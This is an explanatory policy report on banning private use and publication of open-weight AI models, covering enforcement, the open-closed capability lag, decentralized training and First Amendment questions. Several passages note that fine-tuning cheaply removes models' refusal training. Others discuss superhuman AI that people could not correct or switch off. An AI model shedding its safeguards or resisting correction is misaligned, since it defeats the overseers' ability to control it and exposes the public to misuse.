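# Banning private use of advanced AI and filtering the internet for open models: feasibility and civil liberties

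## What would be banned, and why some people want it

Some proposals for preventing dangerous artificial intelligence would forbid private individuals to publish, download, own or run the most capable AI models. Some would also require websites and internet providers to block files and research papers that could be used to build one. Supporters worry about what criminals could do with these models, and about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Any such ban is hard to enforce because a leading model, though very expensive to build, can be copied for almost nothing.

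### What a model is

An AI model is software that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. A computer sets the weights during training by running the model on a huge number of examples and adjusting the weights slightly each time the output is wrong. The language models behind chatbots are trained on trillions of word fragments, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote for the president. The weights stay fixed after training. Running the finished model is called inference.

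Training a model and running it (inference) look very different to a government. Training a leading model takes a data center full of specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Inference takes a copy of the model's weights and a machine with enough memory to hold them.

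How much memory is that? The weights are a file, and its size follows from a short formula:

bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with a trillion parameters, or weights, takes up about 500 gigabytes (GB) if each is stored in 4 bits, since 1,000,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 gives 500 billion bytes. At 16 bits per weight, the same model would take up 2,000 GB. Storing weights in fewer bits is called quantization, and it usually makes the model slightly less accurate. Kimi K3, the largest model available for anyone to download in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a 4-bit copy would take up about 1,400 GB, which fits on a portable drive. Hardly any home has enough fast memory to hold those weights, which is necessary to run the model at a useful speed. A model with 8 billion parameters needs only about 4 GB at 4 bits per weight and runs on a laptop.

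### Services, open weights and open source

ChatGPT users never receive the model's weights. The model runs on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI can refuse a request, keep a record of it, close the account or withdraw the model. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek R1 or Meta's Llama 4, is one whose weights anyone may download. People run it on their own machines or rented ones, and the developer neither sees nor controls what they do with it.

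Many people call these models open source, but most are not. Fully open-source AI comes with its training code and training data, under a license that lets anyone use and change it. Meta publishes Llama with code for inference but not for training, and under a restrictive license, so Bengio and colleagues do not count it as fully open source. The distinction matters for a ban because a government would have to decide which published parts of AI systems to prohibit. A weights file is a finished model. Training code, datasets and research papers show people how to make a new one, and agent software gets more out of existing models by letting them carry out long tasks with little supervision.

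Anyone who has a model's weights can also change them by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further, at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and speakers of a minority language might train one to use their language. A criminal can use the same procedure to train a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

### Misuse by people

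A company that runs its model as a service has several chances to stop that criminal. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, filters inputs and outputs, and can close the account. Only the refusal training reliably comes with a downloaded model, and fine-tuning can undo it. Bengio and colleagues concede that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to do this. But as NTIA pointed out in 2024, anyone who strips the safeguards from a model can then give that version away, so one skilled person can supply many others.

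Nobody can take back an open model after its release. Hugging Face, the best-known model hub (a website that stores models for download), can delete a file, which will stop people who aren't trying very hard to get it, but others will still have copies. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server for a court to shut down. A developer who finds a flaw in a closed model can fix it for every user at once, but someone who has downloaded an open model may never install the fix. The best argument for checking models before release is that a developer can't undo a mistaken decision to release one.

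The harm criminals could do with open models should be compared with what they can already do using search engines, older models and closed models tricked into misbehaving. Officials call the difference marginal risk. NTIA found that the evidence available in 2024 was too thin either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. Models have since become very good at hacking. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reported that the industry expected open-weight models with dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Alexander would still wait before restricting them, because people already get hacked every day and a government will act once the damage mounts. Alexander also points out that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks is zero, but admits that because such attacks are rare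 and AI improves quickly, there may be no small disaster to serve as a warning before a large one. Waiting therefore seems defensible for hacking, but much less so for biological attacks.

### Loss of control over AI that anyone could build

People could lose control of an AI even if nobody intends harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose researchers want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. They write in the *Summary* of their draft treaty that superhuman AI made with today's methods would most likely end in catastrophe, whoever made it. Nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the goals its makers intend, and people may be unable to correct or switch off a system much smarter than they are. If that is right, a well-meaning hobbyist who builds such a system is as dangerous as a terrorist who does.

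At present no hobbyist could build advanced AI, because the computing power costs too much. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the MIRI researchers who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, don't expect this protection to last. In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, on the book's website, they argue that even if the law stopped all new training, people could study existing models, learn something about how intelligence works, and invent methods efficient enough to evade any monitoring. So they want a ban on research as well.

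The scope of a ban depends on which of these dangers it is meant to prevent. To prevent misuse, it would have to keep certain finished files out of public hands, but could leave harmless models and most research alone. Preventing loss of control would mean focusing less on today's files than on chips, training methods and the papers that describe them. Alexander made a version of this point on Astral Codex Ten, arguing that open weights add rather little to the danger of an AI takeover. He reasons that the best closed models run about six months ahead, so the trouble should show up there first, and that a person with a downloaded model can use it without being able to build the next one. The case for restricting hobbyists to prevent loss of control therefore rests on two unsettled claims, that superhuman AI would escape control and that a method exists for building it on modest hardware.

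### The case for leaving models open

Privacy is the most personal of the objections. When inference runs on a person's own machine, no company sees the questions, and for a hospital or a bank this may decide whether it can use AI at all. In February 2026 a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada. Months earlier OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account over posts about gun violence, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, as Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The company's leaders decided against it. One can well think they should have called. But anybody who confides in a chatbot service is writing to strangers who may read along, and a local model has no such readers. (This is of course also why nobody can catch a criminal who uses one.)

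Open models also make people less dependent on a few companies. A service can change its rules, raise its price or disappear. In 2026 the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable for fear of hacking and terrorism, and let it return only after the company promised extra safeguards. Customers had no say in that decision, whereas a model saved on a person's own disk keeps working. Alexander suggests that if much of life comes to run through AI, open weights could make the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs".

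Companies have a commercial version of the same worry. In July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3 had set off talk in Washington of restrictions, many companies, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They want to keep control of their data and avoid being locked in to a single supplier. They also argue that a startup or a university can build on an open model without training its own or paying top prices for every small task, and that this competition holds down the price of closed models too. Many of the signatories have a financial interest, because open models help them sell chips, cloud services or software, but they could still be right about prices. They also accept their opponents' main point, that a developer loses control of weights once they are released and that altered versions are hard to trace.

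Research may be the hardest benefit to replace. Outsiders can study a closed model only through its answers and on its owner's terms. With the weights, they can examine its internals, test for flaws, repeat one another's experiments and try out fixes. People who defend computer networks want models as good as those the attackers have. Open weights also let scientists in poor countries, who could never afford a training run, work with models close to the state of the art. Bengio and colleagues caution that more people examining a model makes it more likely, but not certain, that someone will find a flaw.

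Even Anthropic, the best-known company that did not sign the letter, accepts much of this. Its head, Dario Amodei, wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" and that the company had never advocated a ban. Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that open models do good. The disagreement is over how dangerous a model has to be before the risks outweigh the benefits, and who gets to decide.

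### Five places to enforce a ban

A government that did decide to act could do so at five control points.

| Control point | What the government controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Release | What developers may publish | A developer must pass safety tests before posting the weights |
| Hosting | What websites and cloud companies may store or run | A model hub must delete a forbidden model |
| Network | What internet users can reach | Internet providers must block a foreign download site |
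| Chips | How much computing power a private person may hold | The owner of a large cluster must move it to a monitored data center |
| Home | What people may keep and run | Police search a house for a drive with forbidden weights |

A testing rule applies to a small number of developers, most of them large companies with lawyers, while a power to search homes affects everyone who owns a computer. But if a developer abroad ignores the testing rule, the government has to turn to the hosts, and if they are abroad too, to the network. Once the file is on people's drives, the government can act only through controls on hardware or searches of homes.

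### Who proposes what

The most detailed treaty text is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), under which the United States and China would halt dangerous AI advances while people kept the safe AI they already have. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), less than a tenth of what went into GPT-4, and require monitoring of clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 data center chips. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a stricter limit, perhaps eight such chips per person. The research they would restrict includes ways of training AI on consumer hardware, according to *Article VIII* of the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* book website. *AI 2040*, by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, describes Plan A, a scenario in which the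 US and Chinese governments audit each other's chips and delay superintelligence until 2040.

Plan A would also end the training of new open-weight models after 2030. But it would require companies to publish the research behind their models, which MIRI wants to restrict. Both camps would limit what the public can get, but they disagree about whether the weights or the research is the dangerous part.

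Most current proposals for open models stop well short of searching homes. Alexander, who contributed some of Plan A's text, writes in Astral Codex Ten that under the plan nobody would hunt for existing copies, inspect home computers or require a license for a laptop. MIRI chose its thresholds to exempt most household use. Amodei asks for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight…* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Washington had settled on procurement bans and technical defenses against Chinese models, without a blanket ban.

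Controls can spare the home as long as dangerous AI needs a building full of chips, but that may not last, because chips and methods improve every year. Once the equipment of a university lab is enough, anyone could be hiding it, and halting progress entirely might require measures that look authoritarian, as Alexander acknowledges in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The planners aim to complete their plan within a decade or two, before such measures are needed.

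## What could be built from published parts

Before choosing among these controls, a government would have to find out what people can already make from the published parts of AI systems. Those parts don't include chips, electricity, experienced engineers, or the data and methods that companies keep secret.

### What is public and what is scarce

| Published part | What it contributes | What is still scarce |
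|---|---|---|
| Weights | A finished model, ready to run or change | Enough fast memory for the largest models |
| Training code | The program that adjusts the weights | Thousands of chips, and engineers who can keep them running together |
| Datasets | Examples to learn from | The cleaned, licensed or specially written data that companies keep private |
| Research papers | Methods that worked | Unpublished methods, and the computing power to test new ones |
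| Agent software | A way for a model to use tools and work for hours | A model good enough to make use of it |

Few developers publish everything. Of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none included the description of its training data that the official definition of open source requires. A Swiss public consortium did release the weights, data and code of a national model, but it trained the model on public supercomputers, and anyone repeating the work would need similar machines.

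Chips are the main expense. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026 that the newest open-weight models cost more than $100 million each to train. A company with fewer chips can also run fewer experiments, which slows its research. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, reported in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on computing power the year before as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined. Zhipu nevertheless made GLM-5.3, the open model with the best results on hacking tests in October 2026. Skilled people can evidently make up for part of a shortage of chips, though Zhipu still has far more chips and skilled people than any hobbyist.

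### How far open models trail closed ones

Someone without a data center has to start from the best model that others have published. Researchers usually measure how good that model is by how long it lags behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

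The gap between open and closed models varies by test. Epoch AI combines many standard tests into one capabilities index. On that index, open models lagged by four months on average in early 2026, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap is wider for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute had put the figure at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Open models also trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models*.

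The measured lag also depends on whether developers could see the test questions. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and the score will then overstate what the model can do elsewhere. If developers of open models do this more than developers of closed ones, the private benchmarks measure the lag more accurately.

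Benchmarks also become outdated. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against judging models from every period by one set of tests, because each test reflects the period it comes from. A test that every new model passes will show no gap. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) extended the trend in one popular index, and the extended trend showed open models catching up completely on December 3, 2026. Dborin didn't believe this result, and found that the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. Raschka measured those 93 days on December 3.

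A single number also doesn't show which abilities differ, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, on the blog Interconnects. Lambert predicts that open models will stay close in coding, where there is plenty of public material to learn from and a computer can check the answers, and suspects that the popular index makes them look closer overall than they are. All these comparisons use closed models that the public can buy, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

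A strong general benchmark score is weak evidence of hacking ability, and the two are easy to confuse. In May 2026, Dario Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivaled the American leaders on key benchmarks, which Axios took as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. Barry's later measurement falls within Amodei's range.

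The lag mostly gives regulators advance warning. If these patterns hold, an ability that appears in a closed model will reach a downloadable one roughly two to ten months later. For hacking, the best guess is about six months.

### Running the best open model

The simplest route requires no training. A person downloads a model's weights, loads them on a machine with enough memory and connects the model to agent software. The software gives the model a goal, runs the command the model returns, feeds the result back to the model and repeats this, for hours if necessary.

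Memory is the obstacle. A data center chip such as the H100 holds 80 GB, so a 4-bit Kimi K3, at 1,400 GB, would need 18 of them. At the prices in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), 18 H100s would cost about $450,000, and 18 older chips with the same memory would cost $126,000, not including servers and cooling. A rich enthusiast could pay this, but most people would rent. Fireworks, one of the companies that run open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion word fragments a day by August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March.

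Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run at home on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year. If that still holds, a good gaming computer can now run models that score about as well on benchmarks as the best data center models did in late 2025.

Cloutier and colleagues judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the same coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. Using measurements of how long a task a model can finish, Mozilla found that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, and concluded that either kind is good enough for tasks under eight hours. In the most worrying demonstration, in October 2026, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. So people can already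 use a published model to do something a government might reasonably want to stop, without building a new one.

### Fine-tuning it

In ordinary fine-tuning, a person collects examples of good answers and trains the model to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning, which is more ambitious, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Bengio and colleagues note that a growing part of AI companies' progress comes from work done after the initial training. An outsider with good problems and a reliable way to score the answers could in principle obtain some of the same gains.

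Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes the largest attempt over the internet, INTELLECT-2. The startup Prime Intellect used more than 800 scattered machines to fine-tune QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Most of the machines only generated trial answers for the model to learn from. They could use a copy of the model a few training steps out of date, so slow connections did little harm. Generating the answers took four times as much computing power as the training itself, which made the job well suited to volunteers. Prime Intellect then did a larger run, INTELLECT-3, on centralized hardware.

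Fine-tuning works best for making a model better at one task, and a private person can expect to succeed at that. They are unlikely to produce a better general model than Moonshot's, because the makers of the leading open models do a great deal of fine-tuning before release and have probably already made the easy general improvements.

Removing safeguards is much easier than adding abilities. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite studies in which researchers undid a model's refusal training for a few hundred dollars or less. Those costs are for Llama 2, a 2023 model whose largest version has 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is 40 times that size and would cost more to alter, though presumably still a tiny fraction of what Moonshot spent training it. An altered model isn't more capable than the original, but a government can learn little from safety tests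 of the original about how the altered one will behave.

### Distilling a stronger model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains an open model to produce similar ones. This is cheaper than finding out by experiment how to train a model to give such answers, because the stronger model's owner has already paid for the experiments.

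*America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the investment firm Sequoia, argues that distillation reduces the expensive work of turning a strong model into a nearly leading one. It attributes only part of the Chinese lead in open models to distillation, since Chinese companies also have excellent researchers, substantial computing power and strong models of their own to start from. Good figures for the scale and cost of distillation are scarce because a company that copies a rival's model against the rival's terms has no reason to publish what it spent. One can only guess at the effect from how far other companies lag behind the leaders. Companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power keep reaching a similar level a few months later, and distillation probably explains some of that.

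Distillation would be harder for a private person than it is for Moonshot. Large-scale copying looks different from ordinary use, and the stronger model's owner can limit or close the copier's account. The copier also needs chips for training and an open model good enough to learn from the answers. Some models aren't available to copy. In July 2026, Anthropic was keeping its Mythos model from the public, so outsiders couldn't train on its answers. Distillation helps people follow the leading developers, but it offers little help in overtaking them as long as it relies on their models' outputs.

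### Training a new model over the internet

Running, fine-tuning and distilling all depend on someone else's published weights. Without them, people would have to train a model from scratch, and those without a data center would have to pool their machines. Startups including Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis are trying to train models this way.

The usual way to divide the work is data parallelism, in which every machine (or group of machines) holds a copy of the model and works through its own share of the examples. Each calculates how it would change the weights. The machines then exchange these changes and average them, so that all copies match again before the next batch.

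In a data center the exchange is quick. Big companies can do something similar between distant sites by using spare fiber-optic cables, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains. A home connection is another matter. Epoch AI worked through the case of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, at a typical home upload speed of 60 million bits per second:

2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

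That is the time for one exchange, including both sending and receiving. Training the model took about 235,000 exchanges, so at that rate it would take about 5,000 years.

Researchers have got around most of this. In DiLoCo, each machine takes as many as 500 training steps by itself before the machines share their changes, which cuts the traffic 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. Other methods compress the changes, either by sending fewer bits for each number or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later. The builders of Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, cut the traffic 146-fold with almost no loss, according to Rahman, and their machines spent 94.5 percent of the time computing.

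However, copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and averaging many different copies wastes some of what each has learned. Going from one machine to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. Epoch AI calculates that if this pattern continued, a network of 10,000 machines would need six times as many operations as a single data center to train an equally good model.

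Memory is a separate problem. With data parallelism, every machine has to hold the whole model and the extra numbers that training requires. People with small machines can train a small model on far more examples than is efficient, or they can split the model so that each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. Pluralis used this second method to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a laptop, on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards around the world.

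Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a simulator that combines these losses. For a run the size of GPT-4's, on groups of data center chips joined by ordinary internet connections, it estimates that the hardware would cost about $91 million. Only about a tenth of the computation would improve the model, and the result would be about as good as a model trained in a single data center with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. These numbers are uncertain because the experiments behind the main factors used models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, while the simulator extrapolates to hundreds of copies. Even if the cost estimate is roughly right, such a run would need the budget of a company or a state.

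### Testing the 0.1 percent figure

Alexander wrote in July 2026 that the largest successful run of this kind was about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model. Readers can check this figure against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

| Model | Trained by | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Scattered machines | 6 × 10^22 | 0.01% | About 98 points on Epoch AI's index |
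| Covenant-72B | Scattered machines | 4.8 × 10^23 | 0.1% | About as good as Llama 2 70B, from 2023 |
| Kimi K2.5 | One company | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1% | 148 points |
| GPT-5 | One company | 6.6 × 10^25 | 13% | 150 points |
| Grok 4 | One company | 5 × 10^26 | 100% | 147 points |

The figure is right if Covenant-72B is compared with Grok 4, but compared with GPT-5 it is 0.7 percent. Epoch AI marks its estimates for both closed models as speculative, so "somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percent" would be safer.

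But relative compute is a poor guide to how good a model is. Kimi K2.5 came out about six months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher, with around one percent of the estimated compute. Covenant-72B used about 0.1 percent as much compute as Grok 4, but 8 percent as much as Kimi K2.5. The results in the last column are a better reason to doubt that scattered machines will soon produce anything dangerous. The largest of these runs, reported in 2026, matched a model that Meta had released for free in 2023.

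Epoch AI found that the scale of these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the leading models. At those rates, they would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch thinks the methods could probably work at the largest scale, but it doubts the runs will catch up because the people using the methods are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

### Testing the 5 to 10 percent figure

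Alexander also passed on an estimate from Plan A that somebody who tried to train one leading model on ordinary devices would need 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. A rough calculation shows what one has to believe to get there. Assume 6 billion devices, each capable of a trillion operations a second, about what the graphics chip in a recent phone can do. Assume also that a tenth of the operations do some good, as in Rahman's simulation, and that the run lasts 100 days, or 8.6 million seconds:

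6 × 10^9 devices × 10^12 operations per second × 0.1 × 8.6 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 5 × 10^27 FLOP

A run the size of Grok 4's would then take about 10 percent of the devices, and one the size of GPT-5's a little over 1 percent, so the estimate is plausible as arithmetic. But the assumption that a tenth of the operations are useful is weak, because it comes from a simulation of well-equipped groups of data center chips. Phones have little memory, overheat, run on batteries and drop off the network. If only one operation in a hundred were useful, the Grok 4 run would need nearly every device on Earth. The estimate is best read as a minimum for a model of that size.

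Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, provides a check that doesn't depend on guesses about phones. It was the largest project of its kind and performed 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. Training Grok 4 in 100 days would take 24 times that rate if no computing power were wasted, and 240 times if nine tenths were. Still, Epoch AI calculates that a network the size of Folding@home could do 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days before losses, as many as were used to train GPT-4.

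Paying people might attract more machines than relying on goodwill did. The Bitcoin network, whose members get paid, uses equipment worth about $30 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that the same sum spent on AI chips would be enough for a leading model. A serious organizer would use high-end gaming cards rather than phones. These cards cost less than a tenth as much as data center chips and deliver three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar, according to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* by IAPS, an AI policy think tank. IAPS estimates that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands of them, or even millions, over ten years. An effort on that scale fits a government evading export controls much better than a hobbyist.

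### Running, improving and building

People who argue about private AI tend to conflate three claims: that a private person can run a strong model, that they can improve one, and that they can build AGI. The evidence for the first is very strong. Anyone can rent time on a model a few months behind the leading ones, and many people can run a weaker one at home. The first claim is the one that matters for misuse, because a criminal needs only a model good enough for the crime.

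There is good evidence that private individuals can make a model better at a particular task, connect it to better agent software, or remove its refusals. There is little evidence that they can make the best open model much more capable in general, and none that they can get ahead of the large companies.

Nobody has shown that a private person could build AGI from published parts, or come close. The best model trained from scratch on scattered machines is years out of date. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that someone will discover a method that needs far less compute, and the compute needed for a given level of ability does keep falling. Present evidence can't rule that out. Such a discovery would become more likely if open models got good enough at AI research to look for the method themselves, although they would still need chips to test their ideas.

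An easier way for a private person to get AGI is to wait until a company publishes it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments hadn't stepped in. If something like that happened and open releases came after their usual delay, the weights would be on the internet within a year. Alexander doubts that companies will still publish their weights by then, when a model might cost $10 billion to train. Either way, what private people can do with AI over the next few years depends much more on what a handful of companies choose to publish than on anything hobbyists could build.

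## Whether a government may forbid the publication of a model

A ban on publishing powerful models would mostly affect companies and universities. In the United States, any of them could challenge it under the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". As of December 2026, no court has decided whether a model's weights count as speech. Judges will have to reason from older cases about encryption programs, DVD copying, a bomb design and printable guns. Lawyers who have tried this so far disagree.

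A judge would first ask whether publishing a model's weights is speech. If it is, the level of scrutiny, meaning how strong a reason the government needs, depends on whether the law targets what the weights express or what they do. A law that stops publication in advance may also be a prior restraint, which courts distrust more than punishment afterwards.

| Kind of law | What the government must show |
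|---|---|
| It doesn't restrict speech | A rational reason |
| It restricts speech, but for reasons unrelated to content | Intermediate scrutiny: an important interest, and little more restriction than that interest requires |
| It restricts speech because of its content | Strict scrutiny: a compelling interest, and a rule narrowly tailored to it |
| It forbids a particular publication in advance | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage if publication goes ahead |

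The standard in the last row comes from 1971, when the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

### Are weights speech?

The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech (Mark and Scher, *Governing AI R&D*, 2025). The leading cases come from federal appeals courts called circuits, and each circuit's rulings are binding only in its own group of states.

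In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. US export rules treated encryption as a weapon, so he needed permission to publish. The State Department refused permission for both the program and the paper explaining it. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein, holding that cryptographers use source code, the text that programmers write, to express scientific ideas, much as economists use graphs. The judges gave no opinion on object code, the version a computer runs.

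*Bernstein* is famous for establishing that "code is speech", but it has no legal force because the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government then settled by letting Bernstein post the program (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to the same rules by a professor who wanted to put encryption code on a website. It held that the First Amendment protects all source code, which it compared to a musical score that most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It told the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny.

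Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues that neither case helps somebody who wants to publish weights. Programmers read one another's source code, but even an expert can find out what a file of billions of numbers does only by running the model or analyzing it with other software. People could learn something from the file, but that isn't enough to make it speech. As the legal scholar Orin Kerr pointed out in criticizing *Junger*, you can learn how a padlock works by taking one apart, and that doesn't make a padlock speech. Rozenshtein and two other law professors, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, repeated the argument in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* and added that no human writes the weights. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also conclude in *Securing the Weights* that sharing weights is conduct.

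This argument is weakest when applied to people who use models. Rozenshtein accepts that the government couldn't ban a video game, even though nobody reads its object code, because players have rights too. The reply is that most people use AI through a company's service and don't need the weights. But a service that can refuse questions and keep records isn't a full substitute for a private copy. Courts have also protected things that carry speech but aren't speech themselves. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used.

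Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts, the Supreme Court said that putting together a curated collection of other people's speech is itself expressive. Paradis argues that a language model is such a collection because someone chooses its training data. A model trained on Fox News transcripts will give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's. Paradis also argues that it doesn't matter that people can't read the weights, because a digital photograph is also just numbers until software decodes it.

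But a language model, unlike a photograph, doesn't decode into one particular work. Developers build it to be able to produce nearly anything, including claims that neither they nor the user believes. *NetChoice* was about feeds that people read, whereas users never see a model's training data. Almost every justice in that case also expressed doubt about whether using AI tools counts as protected speech, according to Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* Paradis's argument would be strong against a law that told developers what political opinions their models may have, but it is much less convincing against a law about whether a model can design a virus.

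Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, because engineers write, read and discuss them, but not the weights. Paradis takes almost the opposite view, giving weights stronger protection as a record of speech and algorithms weaker protection as instructions for doing something. Mark and Scher focus on whether people can read the material, while Paradis focuses on what went into it. The Supreme Court has not decided which test applies to a file that a computer made from human writing.

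Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person writes with a model as that person's speech, without giving the model any rights of its own. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies instead on the reader's right to receive ideas, whatever their source. A court may soon have to address whether outputs are protected, in a suit against OpenAI by a widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped a mass shooter plan an attack at Florida State University. She argues that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Protecting outputs would make excluding weights from protection harder to defend, because a ban on the weights also prevents everything a person might have written with them.

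This matters most to people who worry about loss of control, because the research papers and training methods they want to restrict have the strongest claim to protection. A restriction meant only to stop criminals from downloading certain finished models is easier to defend legally.

### Gun files

The most recent appeals ruling on code concerns a product that looks much like a weights file. Defense Distributed publishes files that let a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to anyone in the state who isn't a licensed or registered gun manufacturer. The company sued, and in February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against it.

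In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote that code can be speech but that courts can't assume it is. Whoever invokes the First Amendment must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. Purely functional code gets no protection. Krause warned that a blanket rule protecting all code would put at risk, for example, laws against spreading computer viruses. The court rejected a comparison with music because a score has no purely functional use. It preferred a comparison with navigational charts, which contain information but which courts have treated as products, like a compass. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes the court's approach as a new five-factor test.

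This weakens the case for protecting weights posted without explanation. As with a gun file, anyone with the right equipment can download the weights and use them to do something dangerous. But a university lab might post the same weights alongside a paper so that other researchers can check its findings, which looks much more like communication. The same file could therefore be speech when the lab posts it but not when a company does. A government would struggle to write a ban without knowing which of these publishers it would be dealing with.

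The ruling is also narrow. As The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* points out, the judges didn't hold that all gun files lack protection. Defense Distributed lost because it didn't say enough in its complaint about what the files expressed, and it had turned down a chance to add more. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the decision improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, if they can show that it is expressive.

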